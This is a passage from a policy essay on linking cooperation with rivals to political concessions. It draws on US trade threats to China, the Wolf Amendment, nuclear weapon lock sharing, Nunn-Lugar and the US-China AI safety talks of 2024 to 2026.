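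| Releasing and accounting for political and religious prisoners | Progress | China had freed some important dissidents and given information on Tibetan prisoners, but was still arresting peaceful critics |
| Humane treatment of prisoners, including outside access to prisons | Progress | Nothing |
| Protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage | Progress | Repression continued |
| Allowing foreign radio and television broadcasts | Progress | Talks on radio jamming were under way |

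Secretary of State Warren Christopher concluded that China had not made overall significant progress on human rights, and Clinton agreed. Clinton renewed China's trade status anyway and stopped tying it to human rights. He kept the sanctions Washington had imposed after Tiananmen and added a ban on imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

Clinton said the link had been "constructive" but was no longer useful. He had a motive to emphasize China's concessions, since he was explaining why he would not carry out his threat. Even so, the concessions he listed were limited to emigration cases, paperwork and a few well-known prisoners. China kept arresting critics and did not loosen its hold on Tibet, both of which its leaders considered essential to staying in power.

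### Why the threat was weak

China's leaders had good reasons to think Clinton would back down, though it is hard to know what they privately expected. Clinton himself said that exports to China supported over 150,000 American jobs. In 1994 the GAO, the audit agency of Congress, warned that ending normal trade status could damage American foreign policy, security and economic interests, but also that renewing it without clear progress might hurt the credibility of later threats. Well before the deadline, officials in Beijing could read in the newspapers that senators and business leaders were turning against the policy.

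Washington also wanted China's help in stopping North Korea's nuclear program. As Clinton admitted, no other country had joined the United States in tying trade with China to human rights. If the United States had shut out Chinese goods and China had retaliated, European and Japanese firms could have taken the business that American firms lost.

The size of the penalty made the problem worse. Clinton could only renew or cancel trade status for China's whole economy, so he had no good response to partial progress. Beijing would have had more reason to believe a smaller threat, though it would have hurt China less. Many human rights advocates had by then begun to favor sanctions on part of the economy. Clinton defended his ban on guns and ammunition on similar grounds, calling it discreet and "plainly enforceable."

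Clinton offered another explanation, similar to Stimson's in September 1945. He said a great power hesitates to take even a good step if everyone will think a foreign government forced it to. He added that leadership changes and tension between Beijing and the provinces made it a bad time to ask for reform. These points may well be right, but they also applied in May 1993, when he made the threat.

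He predicted that trade and contact would do more for human rights in the long run. China became much richer over the next three decades, but its government did not open up politically as he had hoped. That is evidence against his forecast, but it doesn't show that the threat would have worked better. Congress didn't revive the threat either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*, by 1998 neither chamber had passed a bill on the subject under Clinton, and members had turned to narrower sanctions.

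### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia persuaded Congress to use the budget of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) to restrict scientific work with China. Congress has kept the restriction in later spending laws. The fiscal 2026 version forbids NASA to spend money on any bilateral program, policy or contract with China or a Chinese-owned company, or to host official Chinese visitors at its facilities. The same ban on bilateral work covers the White House science office, which advises the president on technologies including AI.

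The ban has two exceptions. Congress can authorize a project by law, or NASA can consult the FBI and certify that an activity meets two conditions. The activity must carry no risk of passing on technology or data important to security or the economy, and it must not involve knowing contact with officials whom the US government has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. NASA must send the certification to Congress and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, with details of the agenda and the main participants.

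NASA has used this exception sparingly. It certified an exchange with China over Chang'e-4, which landed on the far side of the Moon in 2019, and later certified that researchers it funds could apply to study rocks from Chang'e-5. Chang'e-6 brought back the first samples from the far side in June 2024, and China offered to share them with scientists worldwide, but the law still largely kept Americans from getting access to them, according to the encyclopedia article *Wolf Amendment*. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports that in practice the law has completely stalled cooperation talks between the two space agencies.

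The human rights clause is an odd condition because it limits which officials NASA can meet but requires nothing of China. Even if Beijing released every political prisoner, the ban would remain until Congress dropped it, and NASA would still have to certify that no sensitive technology was at risk. China therefore has no reason to change its conduct to satisfy the law, and there is no sign that it has done so.

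Supporters mainly defend the amendment as a security measure, and it is fairer to judge it that way. The Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) argues that China has exploited NASA's work for years and the government should enforce the law more strictly. In the debate Payload describes, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute pointed out that the Chinese military is closely involved in the country's space program, even in research at leading universities. He also thought China valued transparency less than the Soviet Union had. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council replied that export rules already protect sensitive technology. He objected that the law rules out small, gradual projects because even these now require a major policy change. Kydd and Osgood both relied on such projects to let rivals test each other.

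China's space program has advanced without NASA. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) lists a modern space station, samples from the Moon's far side and a plan for a permanent lunar settlement by 2040. Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026) reports that China also intends to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. China has looked for other partners as well. *Reaching for the stars, together* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, advertises a "growing architecture of international cooperation" in deep space.

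Isolation did not hold the program back for long, but this progress doesn't prove that the ban backfired. China put an astronaut in orbit in 2003, years before Wolf acted, and it might have moved faster with American help.

The lack of contact may matter more now that both countries are aiming for the same few sites near the Moon's south pole. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports that China has postponed its Chang'e-7 mission to the region until at least 2027, and that American landers are also late. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the United States "may have dodged a bullet," because the Chinese lander could have denied it access to some of the most interesting sites. The two countries' space agencies would normally settle such a problem by talking, but the amendment makes that difficult.

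### Which demands a government will meet

Suppose normal trade is worth 10 units to a rival government, which would lose 3 by meeting an American demand. If p is the chance that Washington will really cut off the trade, the rival's expected loss from refusing is 10p, so it should comply when p is above 30 percent. If other countries would replace 6 of the 10 units, the expected loss from refusing falls to 4p, and the rival should comply only when p is above 75 percent. If giving way in public adds 2 to the loss from complying, the rival would lose 5 by complying and at most 4 by refusing, so even a threat that is certain to be carried out fails. Meeting a demand that endangers the government's hold on power might mean a loss of 12, and no threat to the original trade would be large enough. Proposals to make AI cooperation with China depend on political reform face the same problem.

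The numbers are invented, but they fit the two trade cases well. Moscow and Beijing both made real concessions on emigration, probably because it threatens an autocracy less than other freedoms do. People who leave can no longer organize at home, while a free press would give those who stay a larger audience. Even emigration became hard to concede once Jackson had turned it into a public victory over Moscow. Quiet requests let a government present a concession as its own decision, or not mention it at all. But an outsider can't easily check what the government promised or punish it for breaking that promise.

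Clinton's threat to restrict trade with China was less credible than Congress's conditions on trade with the Soviet Union. Congress only had to keep withholding trade benefits from Moscow, which took no further action and disrupted little existing trade, while Clinton would have had to break up a large trading relationship. This suggests that a state should attach its conditions before cooperation begins, when withholding it disrupts less, although the rival then also has less to lose by refusing. The Wolf Amendment is the most credible of the three conditions, since Congress has enforced it for 15 years, but a credible condition is of little use without a clear demand that the other side could meet.

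Stimson's idea of requiring free speech would have done badly by nearly all these measures. Its one advantage was that in 1945 Stalin had no other supplier to turn to for an atomic partnership, although his spies were already getting him part of what he wanted.

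## Nuclear safety help to rivals without political concessions

Washington could use trade as leverage because Moscow and Beijing wanted it badly. Help with nuclear safety makes poor leverage because the giver benefits too. If a Soviet officer had fired a missile without orders, Americans would have died, so the United States had a reason to make Soviet weapons safer whether or not it trusted Moscow. Stimson's offer of September 1945 required the Soviets to take matching steps, but safety help can be worth giving even if the rival does nothing in return.

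### The lock Washington explained to Moscow

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) says PALs guard against enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and American allies, and notes that allies were the original reason for them. The United States had stationed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and according to the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize one or that a disturbed soldier might try to fire one. Kennedy stopped sending more until there were plans to install the locks. In June 1962, his *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (White House, 1962) committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American troops.

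In the same period, Washington shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were so simple that American officials could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues classify this as unilateral sharing, in which a leader gives technology away out of self-interest.

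The episode is weak evidence for trust-first engagement, since Washington would have gained from safer Soviet weapons even if Moscow had stayed as hostile. But it shows that two governments in an arms race could cooperate on a shared danger without first settling their other disputes.

### China asks for the same help

Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was the first Westerner to see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, which he visited as a private citizen in 1982. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that Agnew's hosts asked for American help with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and that he took the request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it, a decision Agnew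 thought very shortsighted.

The legal argument was weaker for China than it sounds. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but it counts China as a nuclear power because China tested a weapon in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff.

Secrecy was a more serious concern. According to a 2007 New York Times report quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis 2007), the Clinton administration withheld PALs from China in the early 1990s because it feared teaching China too much about American weapons. This had not been a problem with the simple locks of the 1960s, but later ones were probably harder to explain safely. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end." An engineer can hardly describe a lock buried that deep in a weapon without describing the weapon too.

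Washington's refusal left a danger in place. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, concluded in a 1994 paper with colleagues that China kept its weapons safe mainly through strict procedures. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident. The paper also suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If it had, the refusal protected very little.

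### China opens its laboratories first

China behaved much as Osgood would have advised the stronger side to. In 1990 it let five Americans visit Lop Nur and several of its weapons laboratories, although it knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis. When Chinese weapons scientists came to the United States in February 1994, they asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, but the Department of Energy refused.

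That July the State Department approved exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories. Hecker wanted to start with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, and then move on to weapons safety. But officials worried about spying and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea, so they limited the exchanges to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a full system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

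The program ended in 1999, after a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, including basic design information on the W88, a modern submarine warhead. It thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also recommended assessing whether the laboratory contacts could help safety and nonproliferation, but Washington discouraged the contacts, and Beijing broke them off for several years.

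When American officials tried to revive the exchanges in late 2003, General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, insisted on first receiving a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge, could get agreement on "legal" but not on "mutually beneficial," because the Cox report had persuaded too many people in the Bush administration that only China had gained. The letter would not have required Washington to spend money or share secrets. Qian would not drop the demand because the report had led many Chinese to believe that their own weapons pioneers were thieves.

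The two governments worked together through China's civilian nuclear institutes instead. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker credits the cooperation with much better nuclear security on the civilian side, but he does not know how many of the improvements the weapons complex adopted, because the Americans had lost contact with the people who ran it. He helped create the program and so has reason to defend it, but his point about lost access is hard to dispute. By 2026 official engagement on nuclear security had also stopped, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a nonprofit that helped run an unofficial dialogue near Beijing that July.

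### Pakistan's fear of a kill switch

Washington considered giving PALs to Pakistan after the country's nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001. Many government experts favored the idea because they thought terrorists were more likely to get a weapon from Pakistan than from almost anywhere else. But according to the report Lewis quotes, State Department officials and others ruled that the transfer would break both the Nonproliferation Treaty and American law. Their case was stronger than it had been with China, since Pakistan does not count as a nuclear power under the treaty. Some officials also worried, as they had with China, about what the locks would reveal.

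Pakistan, for its part, suspected that American devices might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable its weapons. The United States did help Pakistan guard its arsenal in other ways. In Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), the Pakistani foreign ministry responded that the American account was exaggerated and insisted that Pakistan's "red lines" had always been clear.

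Safety help therefore requires some trust from the recipient, particularly when it comes as finished equipment. Washington had avoided this problem with Moscow by sharing designs, because Soviet engineers could build their own locks and know what was in them.

### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared these decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). The United States helped the Soviet Union and later Russia but failed to share with China and Pakistan. It had good reasons to share in all of these cases, so its motives alone cannot explain the difference.

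Ding's explanation centers on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple safety device by describing it. A complex one requires know-how that is hard to write down, so experts from both countries have to work together without revealing how their weapons work. They are much more likely to manage this if they already know and trust one another. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, similarly argues that earlier contact between experts helped cooperation with Moscow and that a lack of it hurt cooperation with China and Pakistan.

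This fits the 1960s and the Pakistani case well, but it fits China less well. Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1980s, and American scientists had toured Chinese laboratories, before Washington confined the exchange program to safeguards. Hecker first visited Russia's main weapons laboratories only in 1992, yet the Russian program soon went much further than the Chinese one ever did. The scientists in both countries seem to have got on well, but officials in Washington judged the danger differently. They saw the collapse of the Soviet Union as an emergency and China as a growing competitor with an active spying program. Contact between experts may be necessary for sharing complex safety methods, but governments can still stop it.

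### What the Nunn-Lugar program achieved

As the Soviet Union broke up after a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Congress feared that rogue commanders might take control of nuclear weapons, or that someone might steal or sell them. That November it set up the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, usually called Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The program paid to secure, transport and dismantle nuclear, chemical and other weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Congress gave it between $300 million and $475 million a year, according to *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf 2002).

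The environmental group Bellona reported the Pentagon's totals as of July 2002:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 5,970 |
| Ballistic and long-range nuclear cruise missiles eliminated | 1,269 |
| Missile launchers destroyed | 829 |
| Long-range bombers eliminated | 97 |
| Ballistic missile submarines eliminated | 24 |

The program was not responsible for all of these results, because Russia had already agreed to large cuts in arms control treaties. Deactivating a warhead also leaves its nuclear material intact, and Washington did not know what Russia did with most of its uranium and plutonium. But the results were cheap. The United States was spending about $8 billion a year on its own strategic nuclear forces, roughly 20 times the program's usual budget.

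### Six conditions, one of them on human rights

Congress did attach conditions. Each year the president had to certify that every country receiving money was "committed to" six things. Five concerned weapons: spending its own money on destroying them, avoiding excessive military modernization, keeping material from old warheads out of new ones, letting Americans verify the destruction, and complying with arms control agreements. The sixth, which the US Code (2004) still contained, was "observing internationally recognized human rights, including the protection of minorities."

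Most of these conditions required reciprocity on the same issue. The human rights clause was linkage, and it came closest of the six to Stimson's July 1945 idea.

The clause had little effect on Russia. President Clinton certified Russia every year, even though its army was fighting a brutal war in Chechnya for part of that time. His officials pointed to Russia's political reforms, and the words "committed to" let them rely on Russian leaders' promises. The administration did withdraw Belarus's certification for fiscal 1998 because of a pattern of human rights abuses, but Washington had little at stake there. By January 2001 it had set aside $3.3 million to eliminate strategic weapons in Belarus, compared with $935 million in Russia.

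Some members of the House wanted much wider linkage. In 1996 they tried to tie the money to the war in Chechnya and to Russian dealings with Iran, Cuba and other countries, and lost by 220 votes to 202. An attempt the next year to block aid over a planned missile sale to China failed by 215 to 206. Representative Ron Dellums said that using the program this way "cuts off our nose to spite our face." Opponents of this linkage thought about $400 million a year was too little to change Russian foreign policy.

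### How the conditions held up money in 2002

President George W. Bush was the first president to refuse to certify Russia's compliance on chemical and biological weapons. According to Bleek (2002), in *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance*, his administration doubted that Russia had declared all its chemical weapons and complained that Russia allowed little access to its military biological facilities. Officials did not give human rights as a reason. The Clinton administration had similar worries about the weapons but judged that Moscow was committed to keeping its agreements.

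Work under existing contracts continued, but the Pentagon and the State and Agriculture departments could not commit new money. Bellona (2002) reported that the refusal to certify Russia shut down nearly a third of the Pentagon's Nunn-Lugar work there. The Department of Energy's programs continued because they did not require certification.

Bush did not want to stop the program either. The law did not let him override his own finding, so in March 2002 he asked Congress for the power to waive the conditions. Boyd (2002), in *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding*, reports that Bush signed a first waiver on 7 August, releasing more than $300 million. It expired on 30 September, which left less than two months to commit the money. Kucia (2002), in *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction*, describes the longer waiver that Congress passed in November for fiscal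 years 2003 to 2005.

Funding for a plant to destroy chemical weapons at Shchuch'ye in Siberia took longer, because Congress had attached extra conditions, including full disclosure of Russia's chemical arsenal. Russia stored 5,400 tons of nerve agent there, much of it in shells small enough to fit in a suitcase. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Releases Money to Destroy Russian Arms*, two waivers in January 2003 freed $184 million for the plant, along with the rest of that year's Nunn-Lugar budget.

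Moscow made no visible concession to get the money back. Its foreign ministry denied breaking any agreement, accused Washington of lacking concrete facts and warned that mutual trust would suffer. Bush released the funds because he thought the work was important to American security, and the Russians could have predicted that he would. An American threat to stop paying to protect nerve gas from terrorists was never very believable, since Americans were among the likely victims of an attack.

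### Can safety help make a rival more dangerous?

Critics of Nunn-Lugar thought that it helped Russia rearm, because American money for scrapping old missiles let Moscow spend more of its own on new ones. Representative Gerald Solomon complained that the United States was "financing their remodernization." Supporters replied that Russia would put new weapons first in any case, and that without American money it would keep the old missiles as well.

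According to RAND, American officials objected to sharing PALs because they feared that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each ready weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unauthorized launch in a year, and a country keeps 50 ready. The total risk is about 0.5 percent. PALs that halve the risk per weapon would cut this to 0.25 percent. But if the PALs make the government confident enough to keep 150 weapons ready, the total rises to 0.75 percent. When PALs halve the risk per weapon, sharing them backfires only if the rival more than doubles its number of ready weapons in response. If a government has already decided how many weapons to keep ready, PALs can only reduce the danger.

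RAND applies this objection to AI by comparing safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. If Chinese developers could make their models more reliable, China might use them sooner in military systems or essential services, before they were reliable enough. The reply is again that China will do much of this anyway. It already deploys some of the world's most advanced models, so withholding safety methods would do little to slow their ordinary commercial use. The objection is stronger for military uses, where a commander might well hold back a system he did not trust.

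### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A PAL makes a weapon harder to misuse without making it more powerful, but many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the capabilities of the systems they make safe. The table draws on examples from RAND and from Bucknall and colleagues.

| Safety work | How it could help a rival |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people rate highly | It also improves performance, and it can instill whatever values the developer chooses |
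| Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Developers can use the tests to train the model in the same skills |
| Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally | Discoveries have sometimes led to more efficient models |
| Tests of whether a model can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | The tests may reveal secret information about those weapons |

More efficient models would be especially useful to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these methods themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important if AI progress becomes much faster.

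AI also lends itself to sharing more than nuclear weapons do, because much AI safety research is already public, while American warhead designs are secret. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors. Explaining a published method to Chinese officials reveals very little. The main risk is in sharing unpublished work from the leading companies.

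RAND therefore recommends keeping mostly to nontechnical topics, such as how to manage risks, which capabilities should count as red lines, and how to run a government safety institute. Washington might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form and American officials were still debating. Such talks could encourage faster deployment too, but they would reveal few technical secrets.

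Bucknall and colleagues are more willing to include technical work. They think the best candidates are shared protocols and research on verification, or ways for one side to check what the other is doing with AI. Washington and Moscow cooperated on verifying nuclear tests during the Cold War, which helped arms control. Verification seems a better choice than RAND's general caution about technical subjects suggests. A method for checking a model or a data center does not make the model more capable, and neither government would rely on a method that only the other understood, as Pakistan's fear of a kill switch suggests. Using the method is riskier than developing it, because inspections can expose a rival's facilities, as Moscow had reason to fear in 1946.

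Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), including Ding, compared 44 American and Chinese documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* to find topics on which the two governments already agree. They read government policies and company papers in the original languages, marked each passage that discussed a risk or a way of governing AI, and judged how closely the two countries' views matched. Among the risks, privacy was the only major category with weak overlap. The two sides largely agreed that users need to know more about AI systems, and both were concerned about unreliable systems.

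This is useful for choosing an agenda, but it does not show that either government would act on it. The team gathered the documents in April 2024, and one of the main American ones was an executive order by President Joe Biden that his successor has since rescinded. The method also can't detect the problem that stopped PALs from reaching China. In the 1990s both countries wanted Chinese weapons to be safer, but American officials decided that explaining PALs would reveal too much.

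## The official US-China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Washington had been restricting China's supply of AI chips for a year and a half, so it was asking a rival to cooperate on a shared danger while trying to slow that rival down. Either government could have linked AI safety to the chip restrictions. Beijing could have refused to discuss safety until Washington eased them, and Washington could have offered to ease them in return for safety commitments.

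### Export controls before the talks

Developers train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022, US export controls have required a license to sell China the most powerful chips or the most advanced tools for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and the US government tightened the limits in response. Chinese companies could also use chips they could not import by renting computing power from data centers in other countries.

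The Biden administration refused to negotiate over its export controls on chips. When Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, visited Beijing in August 2023, she turned down a Chinese request to ease them and said that the United States did not negotiate on matters of national security. The administration could therefore invite China to discuss AI safety, but it had ruled out easing the controls in return.

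### Geneva, May 2024

Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials at first gave the idea of AI talks "a cold shoulder," partly because they were unhappy with US export controls. He said they changed their minds once they realized that the world expected the two most powerful countries to lead and that Beijing had little to lose. Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to the talks in San Francisco in November 2023.

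The two governments sent different kinds of officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and two economic agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials specializing in AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

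Each side also raised a grievance. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans voiced concern about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC," and that the Chinese took "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. The White House did not explain what misuse it meant. Geopolitechs thinks it probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. If so, Washington raised something close to Stimson's worry of July 1945 about dealing with a police state, but as a complaint rather than a condition.

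China protested the US chip controls but, as far as the public record shows, did not make lifting them a condition for discussing safety. Neither government's summary mentions such a condition, and both governments called the exchange constructive. The Chinese delegation came to Geneva with the controls still in force. Gewirtz's account suggests that the controls delayed the talks, but Beijing dropped its resistance without getting any relief from them.

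The meeting produced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Americans complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussion had not seriously addressed the risks of the most advanced models. Beijing could have been quietly practicing linkage by attending but withholding anything useful while the controls lasted.

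A simpler possible explanation is that the Chinese officials had little to say about AI safety at the Geneva talks in 2024. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that he asked people involved in Chinese policymaking about the subject in September 2025. They said it was on the agenda but that they still did not know what they thought about it.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

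Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Geopolitechs describes as the first formal agreement on this point between the two countries' leaders. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety China, credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement. The talks may well have helped, but Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had also been discussing AI directly with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi.

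Washington did not ease its chip controls in return. On 2 December, about two weeks after the Lima meeting, it tightened them again. So the statement is the clearest case before 2026 of Beijing agreeing to something on AI safety without a US concession on chips.

The statement was also easy to agree to. The United States had already adopted human control as policy in 2022, and it is hard to imagine Xi wanting to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. By Kydd's reasoning, a promise this easy to make reveals almost nothing about the side making it. The statement also left out the more likely danger that an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president, still in full control of the weapons, decides to fire back.

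According to AI Safety China's summary of his views, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants the two governments to agree on red lines and detailed methods for assessing the risks. That agreement would test Chinese and American intentions much better than the Lima statement did, because each government would have to accept limits on systems it might want to build. Sun would also invite Britain, France and Russia to join the statement.

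### Chips become part of the trade bargaining

Official talks on AI safety lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Gewirtz says that Vice President JD Vance and others openly mocked AI safety and that Washington did not want a dialogue. The gap of more than a year is therefore not evidence either way on whether Beijing was holding out for chips.

Meanwhile, Washington was starting to bargain over chips. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China within the earlier limits. It reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of an agreement under which China would resume shipping rare-earth magnets. This exchange broke with the principle Raimondo had stated two years earlier.

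Washington made the trade because Beijing had leverage of its own. China supplies most rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for electric motors, weapons and many other products, and it had restricted exports in response to Trump's tariffs. Trump and Xi reached a wider truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to effectively eliminate its controls on rare earths, stop retaliating against American chipmakers and halt the flow of ingredients for fentanyl. The tariff truce was to last one year, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

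Unlike Stalin in 1945, Beijing has something comparable to withhold, its rare earths. If Washington tried to make AI cooperation depend on a concession elsewhere, Beijing could hold them back until Washington made a concession of its own, and this would affect American factories within months.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Anyone hoping to exchange chips for safety commitments could see this as a wasted opportunity, since Washington gave away part of what it had to offer for money alone.

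But it is uncertain how much China would have conceded in return for the H200. Chinese AI companies wanted Nvidia chips, but Gewirtz says Chinese regulators were forbidding the purchases because they worried about giving Washington leverage. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind.

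Poast's study of alliances found that an offer of trade helped only in the period when governments generally welcomed trade. A chip that Beijing tells its own companies not to buy is a poor inducement. The administration still withheld Nvidia's best chips. Beijing might value those more, but it would have the same fear of depending on them.

### How Mythos changed Washington's mind

In the spring of 2026 the AI company Anthropic began briefing officials on Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software weaknesses. According to Geopolitechs, it also seemed able to quickly turn them into working attacks, and Anthropic let only its own researchers and a few vetted outsiders use it. Gewirtz thinks the change in the administration's attitude was directly tied to Mythos, because officials realized that the dangerous capabilities already existed. On 24 April a Treasury official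 told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in May.

American fear of Mythos became a reason to talk to China because Chinese developers were not far behind. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimated that they would match it within six to twelve months. The US government's AI testing center put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American ones. If Washington restricted access to its most dangerous models and Beijing did not, criminals and terrorists could use a comparable Chinese model a few months later.

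Stimson thought it was unwise to wait, even though he had been told to expect a monopoly of four to twenty years. The case for an early approach is stronger when the lead is only months. But a short lead also makes chips more valuable, because stricter controls on them might lengthen the lead. Mythos gave Washington reason both to open talks and to tighten the controls, and Washington did both over the next six months.

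Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers inferred from the timing of the offer that the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. If the United States made the offer because its lead was shrinking, the offer is little evidence of goodwill, since a hostile American government would have had the same reason to make it.

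### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The two sides had not resolved their other disputes when Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several recent American measures, including sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike US forces. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI. Under a strict linkage policy, any of these disputes could have kept AI off the agenda.

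On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. Bessent nevertheless counted the planned AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

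Trump seemed unsure what he wanted. He told Fox News, in an interview Geopolitechs reproduces, that the two leaders had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other." Bessent had the narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. That aim is easier to combine with competition, because neither government gains when a criminal gang gets such a model.

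The new Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods," which CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* takes to mean that advanced chips, AI and export controls stay "outside the room." The board therefore did not bring chips and AI into one negotiation, which made it harder for trade negotiators to exchange cooperation on AI safety for something else, at least through the board. But officials still had no obvious place to settle the Chinese complaint about chips, which had come up in Geneva.

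Chinese scholars who wrote about the summit mostly asked for reciprocity on AI itself. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange information on reporting incidents and testing models, and said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules written by the United States alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and recommended narrow topics where the two countries clearly shared the risks. These scholars do not speak for the government, though AI Safety China considers them influential in the Chinese debate.

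The chip controls made cooperation harder, even though chips were not a condition of it. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts thought that as long as Washington kept tightening its restrictions, Beijing could not be sure whether safety proposals were meant to protect both countries or to hold China back. Some also worried that Congress or a later president would undo any agreement. In stag hunt terms, the controls lowered p, the chance that the other side would cooperate in good faith, without changing the payoffs of cooperation.

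### The September agreement

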